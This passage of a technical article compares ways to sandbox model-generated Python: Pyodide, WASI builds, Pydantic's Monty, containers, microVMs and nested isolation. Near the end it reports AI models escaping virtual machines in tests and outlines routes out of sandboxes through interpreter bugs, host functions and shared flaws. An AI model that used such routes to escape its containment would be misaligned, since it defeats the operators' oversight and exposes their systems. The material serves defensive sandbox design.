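A package written entirely in Python fails in the same way if it depends on one that has only native wheels for other platforms. marimo's *MW003*, a check for Python notebooks that run in the browser, therefore covers both direct and indirect dependencies. An operator can check these before deployment and tell the model which libraries are available.

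### Standards and the package index

Until spring 2026, developers couldn't publish Pyodide builds on PyPI. Pyodide's maintainers built and hosted more than 300 packages themselves and reviewed each new one by hand. PEP 776 made Emscripten an official platform from Python 3.14 onwards, at tier 3, the lowest of CPython's three levels of support. PEP 783 has also been accepted, and PyPI began to support its wheels on 21 April 2026. By 13 June, Willison could find 28 packages that used the new wheel tags, including onnx, which handles machine-learning models, but not VTK.

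The new system moves the work from Pyodide's maintainers to each library's maintainers. Pydantic, whose data-checking library has a core written in Rust, describes the process as "pretty convoluted". Each Python version needs its own Emscripten version and its own Rust version, and a release of Pydantic's core already included 119 wheels for various platforms. If a library's maintainers publish a Pyodide wheel once and then stop, users of the next platform version can't install it.

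It also ends the manual review, so a service that lets a model install anything from PyPI now accepts WebAssembly modules that nobody at Pyodide has looked at.

CPython's own Emscripten build, which lacks the JavaScript bridge, gains little from this so far. Chatham notes that the build does not support packages and that nobody distributes it in compiled form.

WASI is officially the better-supported platform, at tier 2 since Python 3.13, but it has no standard wheel tag, so library authors have no agreed way to publish native extensions for it. Cannon (2025) explains in *PEP 816* that code built with one version of the WASI development kit may not work with code built with another. From Python 3.15, the Python project fixes the versions of WASI and the kit when a release reaches its first beta, to give library authors a stable target.

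This rule probably delays networking until Python 3.16 at the earliest, unless CPython's steering council makes an exception. CPython skipped WASI 0.2, and WASI 0.3 came out on 11 June 2026. *Python WASI (wasm32-wasi) build* shows that CPython had a separate 3.15 branch by 7 May, and CPython normally creates that branch at the first beta. Python 3.15 is therefore likely to stay on WASI 0.1, without sockets.

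### Three interpreters compared

| | Pyodide | CPython for WASI | MicroPython in Wasmtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python version | 3.14 | Follows CPython's releases | Its own version of Python 3 |
| Packages | Over 300 from the project, some on PyPI, and most pure-Python ones | Pure Python, plus whatever the builder adds | A small subset of the standard library |
| NumPy and pandas | Yes | Not in the official build | No |
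| Loading extensions at run time | Yes | No, the builder links them in | No, the builder links them in |
| Threads | No | No | No |
| Subprocesses | No | No | No |
| Sockets | Experimental, in Node.js only | No | No |
| Memory ceiling | 4 GiB | 4 GiB | 4 GiB |

Pyodide numbers its releases after the Python version, and JupyterLite's *Changelog* shows that Pyodide had reached 314.0.6. Pyodide lacks threads partly by choice. Emscripten can build programs with threads, but it warns that combining threads with loading extensions at run time is experimental and may cause crashes. Pyodide's developers chose extension loading over threads, because without it users couldn't add NumPy as a separate package.

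Pyodide does not support threads, but `import threading` succeeds, and a program fails only when it tries to start a thread. Code that checks for thread support by importing the module therefore gets a false positive.

The official WASI build also lacks some commonly used Python libraries. *State of WASI support for CPython*, a March 2026 post on snarky.ca by CPython's WASI maintainer, still listed zlib, the usual compression library, as future work. A later task list on snarky.ca adds the SQLite database and several others. It rules out OpenSSL, which Python uses for encrypted connections, because WebAssembly can't guarantee that an operation always takes the same time, and differences in timing can reveal a key. Even with sockets, this build therefore couldn't open an `https` address in the usual way.

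Pyodide's 32-bit addresses limit its memory to 4 GiB. The interpreter, the libraries and every temporary copy must fit within that limit, and pandas often needs several times the size of the file it reads. A 64-bit build would raise the limit but bring back explicit bounds checks on memory accesses. Pyodide would also have to change how it passes pointers to JavaScript.

### Speed

Python code in WebAssembly runs through two layers, the runtime and the interpreter. *WebTigerPython* (2024), a paper on a Pyodide-based programming environment for schools, measured the resulting slowdown with a loop that repeats a short calculation two million times. Ordinary CPython took 0.14 seconds and WebTigerPython took 0.38, or 2.7 times as long. Pyodide's developers put the figure at 3 to 5 times, according to *Pluot* (2026), a paper on visualisation software.

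The way an application runs Pyodide can affect speed far more. PyodideU, another teaching tool, took 107 seconds on the same loop. It runs Python on the browser's main thread and keeps interrupting the program so that the page can respond. A server that runs Pyodide in a worker or a separate process doesn't need these interruptions.

Libraries with native extensions spend most of their time in compiled code, which should lose less speed. *Performance of WebAssembly Runtimes in 2026* (2026) timed libsodium, a C library for cryptography, and found Wasmtime and Wasmer close to native speed. Node.js was much slower than native on the same kind of WASI program. These results are a rough guide to NumPy, because cryptography mostly uses integers and NumPy mostly uses floating-point numbers. Native NumPy can also use several processor cores and vector instructions wider than WebAssembly's 128 bits,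 so large matrix calculations probably lose more speed than the libsodium test suggests.

*Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) reports a much larger gap between Python inside the runtime WasmEdge and WALL-E, a system that calls ordinary Python outside WebAssembly. WALL-E was on average 689 times as fast with jsonschema, a library that checks data, and 449 times as fast with a library that converts Markdown text. Running the work in 1, 8 or 32 chunks made little difference, so the overhead of individual calls was not the main cause of the gap.

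The paper attributes the slowness to the extra layer of running an interpreter inside a runtime. But Pyodide has the same two layers and was only about three times as slow as CPython in the loop test. WasmEdge itself is a more likely explanation, since it can interpret a module instead of compiling it. In the libsodium benchmark, WasmEdge's latest stable release was also unusably slow on the benchmark author's machine. An operator would therefore do better to time the specific interpreter and runtime together than to rely on a general figure for "Python in WebAssembly".

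The slowdown matters little for the sales question. If pandas takes 20 milliseconds on an ordinary server, five times as long is still only a tenth of a second, which is less than the model takes to write the program. But a ten-minute simulation written in plain Python could take 30 to 50 minutes in WebAssembly.

### Four tasks for an agent

**Arithmetic on a table.** Pyodide runs the three lines of pandas from the first section unchanged. They fail in the official WASI build at `import pandas`, but the model can get the same answer from the standard library:

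```python
import csv
from collections import Counter
totals = Counter()
with open("sales.csv") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        totals[row["product"]] += float(row["revenue"])
print(totals.most_common(5))
```

This version fails if the user uploads an Excel file, because an `.xlsx` file is a compressed archive and the official build has no zlib. The host can avoid the problem by converting the file first. With MicroPython, it is also safer for the host to pass in the rows as JSON, because the small standard library may not include a module the program would otherwise need.

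Pyodide includes Matplotlib, so a program can draw a chart and save it as an image in the in-memory file system. The host then has to copy the image out. A program that tries to open a window fails, because Pyodide leaves out `tkinter`, Python's standard toolkit for windows. The other two interpreters have no Matplotlib, but their programs can write a simple chart as SVG, a text format for drawings, or return the numbers for the application to chart. Returning the numbers is usually better, because the application's own charting code is more reliable than SVG written by a model.

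Python's `socket` and `urllib.request` modules don't work in Pyodide, but according to Pyodide's *Migrating from Native Builds*, requests, httpx, urllib3 and aiohttp detect Pyodide and use JavaScript's `fetch` instead. Most model-written code uses one of these libraries, so a simple download usually succeeds if the host allows network access. The program has little or no control over certificates, proxies and timeouts. In a browser, it also can't read a reply from another site unless that site permits it. Node.js and Deno don't have this restriction.

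With CPython for WASI, the request fails because there are no sockets, so the host has to supply a replacement. According to PyMode's *Limitations*, the project runs CPython 3.13 for WASI on Cloudflare's service and provides its own modules, `pymode.http` and `pymode.tcp`. A model won't use these modules unless the operator describes them in its instructions. MicroPython in Wasmtime also needs a host function to make the request.

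A coding agent fixing a repository usually begins by running git to see what has changed, then edits the code, compiles it and runs the tests. None of the three interpreters can run git or the compiler, because `subprocess` cannot start another program. WebAssembly has no instruction for doing so, and neither Emscripten nor WASI 0.1 provides a working substitute.

Some of the tests may still run. If the repository contains only Python, the host can copy the files in and let the interpreter run the tests without starting another process. Pydantic tests its library in Pyodide this way and skips the tests that need threads or other missing features. But a service can't use Pydantic's setup as is for untrusted code, because it uses Pyodide's command-line Python, which, according to Chatham, gives the program access to the entire host file system.

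The host could run git for the agent, but it would have to prevent the guest from changing git's settings, because those settings can make git start other programs. For a project in C or Rust, the host would also have to run the compiler and then the compiled tests, which are code the model wrote. Most of the risky work would then take place outside WebAssembly.

### Ways round the limits

**WASIX** is an extended version of WASI from the company Wasmer. It adds much of what Unix programs use, including threads, sockets and the ability to start other processes. Those processes must also be WebAssembly modules, so an agent fixing a repository needs a WASIX build of git, the compiler and every tool that the tests call. Ordinary calculations still run as compiled code, so they should be about as fast as in any WebAssembly program.

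Each function WASIX adds increases the security risk, because it is more host code that has to check hostile input while several guest threads may be changing the same memory. Threads with shared memory also help a program measure time precisely, which makes Spectre attacks easier. This is partly why browsers require special settings before allowing such threads. WASIX isn't part of the WASI standard and Wasmtime doesn't support it, so an operator who depends on it also depends on Wasmer for fixes.

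**WALL-E passes work to the host.** The guest sends a request over the network to an ordinary Python process, which has every native library and runs at full speed. But the library runs outside the sandbox, so linear memory no longer confines errors in its C code, and an attacker who exploits such an error may gain whatever access that process has.

A host function that calls native Python exposes far less if it only validates a JSON document than if it runs any pandas expression. The operator can limit the damage by putting the native Python process in a container, but that container could run the whole program, with no need to connect a native process to the WebAssembly sandbox.

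**Emulating a Linux machine** gives the most complete compatibility. Projects such as v86 and container2wasm emulate a processor in WebAssembly and boot a real Linux kernel on it. Git, a C compiler and the test suite can then run without being recompiled, and they can use threads and subprocesses.

This approach keeps most of WebAssembly's protection. The emulated kernel is only data and code inside the guest, so a program that takes control of it must still escape linear memory to harm the host. The emulator needs few host functions, perhaps just enough to read a disk image and exchange text, though downloading packages also requires a network connection.

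Emulation is slow because a processor emulator needs several real instructions, and often many, for each one it imitates. If that made a test suite 30 times slower, a two-minute run would take an hour, and a coding agent may run the tests after every change. The kernel, the compiler and the tests also have to share the emulator's memory, which a 32-bit module limits to 4 GiB. A microVM starts the same Linux system but lets the real processor execute most instructions directly, so emulation makes sense mainly where the operator can't use a microVM, such as in a user's browser.

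## When developers choose containers, virtual machines or a restricted interpreter instead

In January 2026, LangChain and Pydantic, which both make agent software, retired sandboxes that ran Pyodide under Deno. LangChain directed its users to hosted services, and Pydantic wrote its own Python interpreter.

### Two retired Pyodide sandboxes

LangChain Sandbox is a Pyodide package from LangChain, which makes open-source tools for building agents. LangChain advertised it as a way to run untrusted Python without Docker or a remote service. But LangChain warned on the package page that each run took a few seconds to start and that applications couldn't access the files a program wrote. If a program saved a sales chart as an image, for example, the application couldn't retrieve it.

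LangChain archived the project on 14 January 2026. In the repository, LangChain advises against using the package in production and recommends hosted sandboxes or the code tools that model providers run themselves. It gives no reason. Slow start-up may have contributed, since the repository's example took 2.9 seconds to make an array of three numbers. The *Sandboxes* reference page for LangChain's newer agent library lists connections to Modal and Daytona, which run sandboxes on their own machines, and to Deno's hosted service.

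Pydantic archived mcp-run-python on 30 January. The program gave agents a Python tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. In the project's repository, Pydantic's *MCP Run Python* explains that the company found no way to run Python in Pyodide that was both safe and reasonably fast. It lists three dangers, all of which follow from Python's access to JavaScript or from Deno's lack of a good memory limit:

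- A program can tamper with the JavaScript runtime and so change how later programs run.
- It can read or write any file that the runtime can.
- It can use up all the machine's memory.

Pydantic had Deno install the packages in one run and execute untrusted code in a second run, which had no permission to change the packages. This protected the files on disk but not the JavaScript objects in memory, which one program could alter before the next one ran.

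Starting a new process for each user or job prevents that, but it is slow. In timings that Pydantic published later, starting Deno and Pyodide took 2.7 seconds, while ten short commands in a running process took 35 milliseconds. An operator could hide the delay by starting processes in advance and using each one once, though every waiting process takes up memory.

Pydantic says Pyodide and Deno work as advertised but were not designed to contain untrusted code. The retired package still gets 6,588 downloads a week, according to DepScope's *mcp-run-python*, a page on a site that rates software packages. The page labels the package "safe to use" but lists two security advisories from 2026 with no fixed version, one of which describes a sandbox escape.

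Projects have left Pyodide, or changed how they run it, for different reasons. n8n switched to a native runner and Grist moved from Node.js to Deno for security. Pydantic cited both security and speed. LangChain stopped maintaining its package, but it is unknown whether the work of maintaining it was the reason. None of the four cited missing libraries, and Pydantic's replacement runs far fewer libraries than Pyodide.

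### Monty, a restricted interpreter

Monty is Pydantic's interpreter for a subset of Python 3.14. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, the documentation for an early version, Monty reads the program with the parser from Ruff, a Python code checker, then runs it on an interpreter written in Rust. It contains no part of CPython and no C code.

Monty can handle ordinary calculations, loops, functions and classes, but it has a limited standard library and no third-party packages. Its classes can't inherit from built-in types such as `list`. In May 2026 Willison had Claude Code examine Monty, and *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) reports that unsupported features generally produced ordinary errors. A model can read such an error and try a simpler program.

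The pandas program for the sales question fails in Monty, but the host can pass in the rows of the spreadsheet and let the model's code add them up. The code below does this for sales in several currencies, using the narrow `get_rate` function suggested earlier:

```python
total = 0
for currency, amount in sales:
    total += amount * get_rate(currency, "2026-09-30")
print(total)
```

The host supplies `sales` as data and `get_rate` as a host function. Each time the program calls `get_rate`, this happens:

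1. Monty finds that the program has not defined the name and looks it up among the functions that the host has supplied.
2. It pauses the program and sends the host the function's name and arguments.
3. The host runs its own `get_rate`, with all the host's permissions, and returns a number.
4. Monty continues from the point where it paused.

The host can save the paused program's state, including the unfinished call, in a few kilobytes. This suits actions that need a person's approval. If a program calls `send_email`, the host can save the program's state, ask the user, and resume the program the next morning on a different server. A microVM can also pause, but Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* points out that its saved memory takes up hundreds of megabytes and that the host can't determine from it what the program was waiting for.

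A Monty program starts with no access to files, the network or other programs, much like a WebAssembly module with no imports. It can read the clock unless the host prevents this, and the host can give it access to chosen directories. As with any sandbox, a carelessly written host function can undo these restrictions.

A memory bug in the interpreter is more dangerous in Monty than in WebAssembly. If CPython corrupts its memory inside Wasmtime, the damage stays in linear memory. Monty normally runs as machine code in an ordinary process, without that barrier. In its security documentation, Pydantic describes Monty as a language-level sandbox, with no container, virtual machine or system call filter. The whole interpreter therefore has to be free of serious memory errors, which is a large part of why Pydantic wrote it in Rust and left out so much of Python.

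### How much faster is it?

Pydantic timed several sandboxes, most of them on a Mac in September 2026. It measured how long each took to provide a clean sandbox and run `1 + 1`, then how long ten further commands took:

| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| CPython in Wasmtime, compiled in advance | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
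| Daytona, a hosted service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The comparison favours Monty because Pydantic started Monty's processes in advance but started the others from scratch. Creating Monty's process pool as well takes about 5 ms, so Monty would still have come first.

The ten-command test is less fair because Monty kept its variables between commands, while the others had to repeat all the earlier commands each time, running 55 commands in total. An operator can avoid the repetition by keeping an interpreter open, as Willison did with MicroPython in Wasmtime. Most of the start-up figures are also single measurements. Docker on a Mac runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a Linux server might give quite different times.

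CPython in Wasmtime took 16 ms to start when already compiled, but about 340 ms when Wasmtime had to compile it first. Daytona advertises creation times below 90 ms, but when Pydantic repeated its test from cloud servers to rule out a slow local connection, creation took between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds.

A person waiting for one answer would hardly notice the difference between 1 ms and 200 ms, because the model takes longer than that to write the program. The difference matters more when an agent runs hundreds of small programs or a server has thousands of users.

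### Monty's security record

In April 2026, Pydantic tested Monty by running people's code on a public server where only Monty protected a secret, and offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out and read the secret. According to *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026), a researcher named Owen Kwan did so in less than 48 hours.

Two bugs together let an attacker escape Monty and run code on the server. Monty could discard an object that a program was still using, and some `unsafe` Rust code was safe only if that never happened. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw. Hewitt argues that without the `unsafe` code, the other bug would probably have caused only a crash or a wrong answer. If Monty had been running inside WebAssembly, the same memory error would probably have damaged only the guest.

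The contest also exposed the main drawback of running an interpreter inside the application. Prefect, a company that uses Monty in its agent software and helped pay for the second contest, warned that with an embedded sandbox, an escape "is a host compromise" (quoted in Colvin, 2026, *Hack Monty 2*).

Nobody escaped in the second round, which began on 30 May with a prize of $10,000. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that the company had moved Monty into a separate process by August. A crash now ends only that process, and the host can kill it if Monty's own time limit fails. The process starts with no environment variables, so passwords stored in the host's variables don't reach it. But an attacker who breaks out of Monty still has the application's operating-system permissions, so the operator has to restrict the process as well.

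Pydantic planned to publish version 1, with a stable API, after a third round in August, and the package has since reached version 1.7.0. Monty's record is still short, and a contest without a winner is weaker evidence than a contest with one, because the best attackers may not have tried. By default, Monty sets no limits on time or memory and reuses each process for up to 1,000 sessions, so an attacker who took over a process might see later users' data. Pydantic recommends a new process for every session when users don't trust one another.

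### Four ways to enclose a program, and Monty

Pydantic doesn't expect Monty to replace full Python everywhere. Its *Logfire sandboxes* announces an interface that will offer Modal's hosted sandboxes alongside Monty, with an example that installs NumPy. Operators who need libraries like NumPy usually choose among WebAssembly, containers, gVisor and microVMs.

Blaxel, which sells sandboxes, advises in *How to run untrusted LLM-generated code safely in production* that ordinary containers are suitable for software from a trusted supplier but not for unreviewed code from a model, because one flaw in the shared kernel could give a program access to other customers' containers. gVisor and microVMs both reduce this risk, and the processor helps isolate a microVM from the host.

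The isolation in a microVM doesn't have to use much memory. *Deno Sandbox*, an article about the product described below, puts Firecracker's overhead at less than 5 MiB per microVM. The guest's kernel, Python and libraries use much more memory.

| Approach | Code that must be correct to protect the host | Start-up | Memory per instance | Software that runs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
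| WebAssembly in Wasmtime | Validator, compiler, runtime and host functions | 16 ms for CPython compiled in advance | What the guest uses, up to the host's cap, plus the runtime's records | Programs compiled for WebAssembly, and mostly pure Python | Short calculations, plug-ins |
| Container | The host's kernel and the container software | 195 ms in Pydantic's test | What the program uses, with little overhead | Nearly all Linux software | Code the operator trusts, or an inner layer |
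| gVisor | gVisor, plus the part of the host's kernel that it uses | Close to a container's | A container's, plus gVisor's own | Most Linux software | Untrusted code where virtual machines are impractical |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine software and the host kernel's support for it | Usually under a second | Under 5 MiB for Firecracker, plus a whole Linux system | Nearly all Linux software | Coding agents, services with many customers |
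| Monty | The interpreter and host functions | 0.8 ms from a waiting pool | About 2 MB, plus what the program uses | A subset of Python, with no packages | Short programs that call the host's tools |

Every option in the table also depends on the processor working correctly. The start-up times come from different machines and tests, so only large differences between them are informative.

An operator can also run the sandbox on a hosted service. A program that escapes then reaches the provider's computer instead of the operator's, but the operator has to send the code and its data to another company and depend on that company's security and prices.

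### Deno's own microVM service

Deno's runtime already had a permission system when the company introduced Deno Sandbox, a hosted microVM service, in February 2026. Deno said its customers were building products that ran a model's code immediately, without review, and that this code used real passwords to call other services. In Deno's view, these customers needed to control network connections and keep passwords from leaking, as well as limit what the code could do on the machine.

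Deno (2026) says that each of its sandboxes is a separate Linux microVM, built on Firecracker, with its own files, processes and network, and that it boots in under a second. A coding agent can use git, compile a project and run the tests in this sandbox, none of which it can do with the WebAssembly interpreters described earlier.

Customers still have to configure the service. According to documentation from LangChain, whose agent library can use it, each sandbox gets two processors and between 768 MB and 4 GB of memory, with full network access by default. A program that reads private data could send that data anywhere until the customer restricts network access.

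Deno Sandbox runs on Deno's hosting platform, Deno Deploy. Dubey (2026), in *Cloudflare Acquires Deno*, reports that customers have six months from 9 October 2026 to move off that platform. Anyone who chose the service to avoid maintaining Pyodide and Deno may soon have to move again. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the application's interface to the sandbox to a few functions for starting a job, passing in files and collecting the result.

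### Why heavier is not always safer

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an AI model repeatedly escaped from ordinary virtual machines in an August 2026 test by the security company Trail of Bits. Developers therefore can't assume that a virtual machine is safe just because it imitates more of a computer than other sandboxes do.

An ordinary virtual machine can imitate many devices, including a display, and each one needs code on the host to handle the guest's requests. Firecracker leaves out most of these devices. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but that vulnerabilities remained. Virtual machines vary too much in security to be judged as a group, so an operator should ask which devices the guest can use and how quickly fixes reach the host.

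Strong isolation also does not guarantee control over a program's data. In October 2026, researchers reported that a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service, could let an agent send data outside its approved destinations (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

WebAssembly can offer less to attack than a badly configured virtual machine, particularly if it runs a fixed interpreter with two or three host functions. But Wasmtime has also had bugs that let code escape the sandbox, so choosing it over a virtual machine means relying on different code that may also have flaws.

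### One sandbox inside another

An operator who doesn't want to rely on a single barrier can put one sandbox inside another. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, does this when it tests whether models can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes its container doesn't reach real systems.

A service that runs spreadsheet programs could give each customer a microVM, start a restricted process in it for each job, and run Python in Wasmtime inside that process. Suppose a hostile program exploits a compiler flaw. It would have to get through these layers:

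1. **WebAssembly.** Normally this layer confines the program to linear memory and the permitted host functions. The compiler flaw gives the program access to the rest of the process, which should contain no passwords and no other job's data.
2. **The restricted process.** It runs under an account that can open only the current job's files, and a filter blocks most system calls. The filter has to allow a few that Wasmtime needs, for example to make more memory usable. To go further, the attacker needs a kernel flaw that these remaining calls can reach.
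3. **The microVM.** The kernel that the attacker has now taken over belongs to the microVM. It may hold the same customer's other jobs, but reaching another customer requires a flaw in the virtual machine software or in the host kernel's support for it.

The outer layers also back up Wasmtime's own limits, and the microVM caps the memory of all the customer's jobs together.

This arrangement need not be slow. The service starts one microVM for each customer and keeps it running while the customer is active, so each job waits only for a new process and interpreter. Sharing one microVM among all customers would save memory, but a kernel flaw in it could expose all of their data.

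Pydantic sells a layered version of Monty that runs the interpreter in a container, which the operator can place on a separate machine. An attacker who escapes from Monty reaches an otherwise empty container. In Pydantic's tests, creating a sandbox took about 2 ms and running ten commands took 5 ms, excluding real network delay. In February 2026, Willison tried running Monty inside WebAssembly, as described in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*. An attacker who exploited a memory error in Monty would then still have to escape from WebAssembly.

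Layers of sandboxing help most when they fail for different reasons. Putting a container around a process with filtered system calls adds less protection than it seems to, because the same kernel enforces both and one kernel flaw could defeat them together. Running one copy of Wasmtime inside another would also be a poor choice, since an attacker might be able to use the same flaw twice. A Spectre-type flaw in the processor might leak data through both WebAssembly and a virtual machine.

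A host function can also let an attacker bypass every layer. If `get_rate` runs in the main application, the guest's request passes out of WebAssembly, the process and the microVM by design, so an attacker can exploit a bug in that function to reach the application without escaping from any of them. Code that reads the guest's results has the same weakness. Pydantic's software treats every message from a Monty process as hostile and discards any process that breaks the message rules.

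A host function that runs outside both sandboxes can account for most of the risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 2% chance of escaping WebAssembly and a 1% chance of escaping the microVM. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.02%. Adding a 0.5% chance of a serious bug in the host function raises the total to about 0.52%. Halving the chance of escape from either sandbox would barely change that total, but moving the host function into a small separate process with access only to exchange rates would remove most of the risk.

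The two layers may not be independent in practice either. The same team usually updates both, so a team that is months behind on Wasmtime updates may also be behind on Firecracker and the kernel. An attacker could then combine published flaws without discovering a new one.
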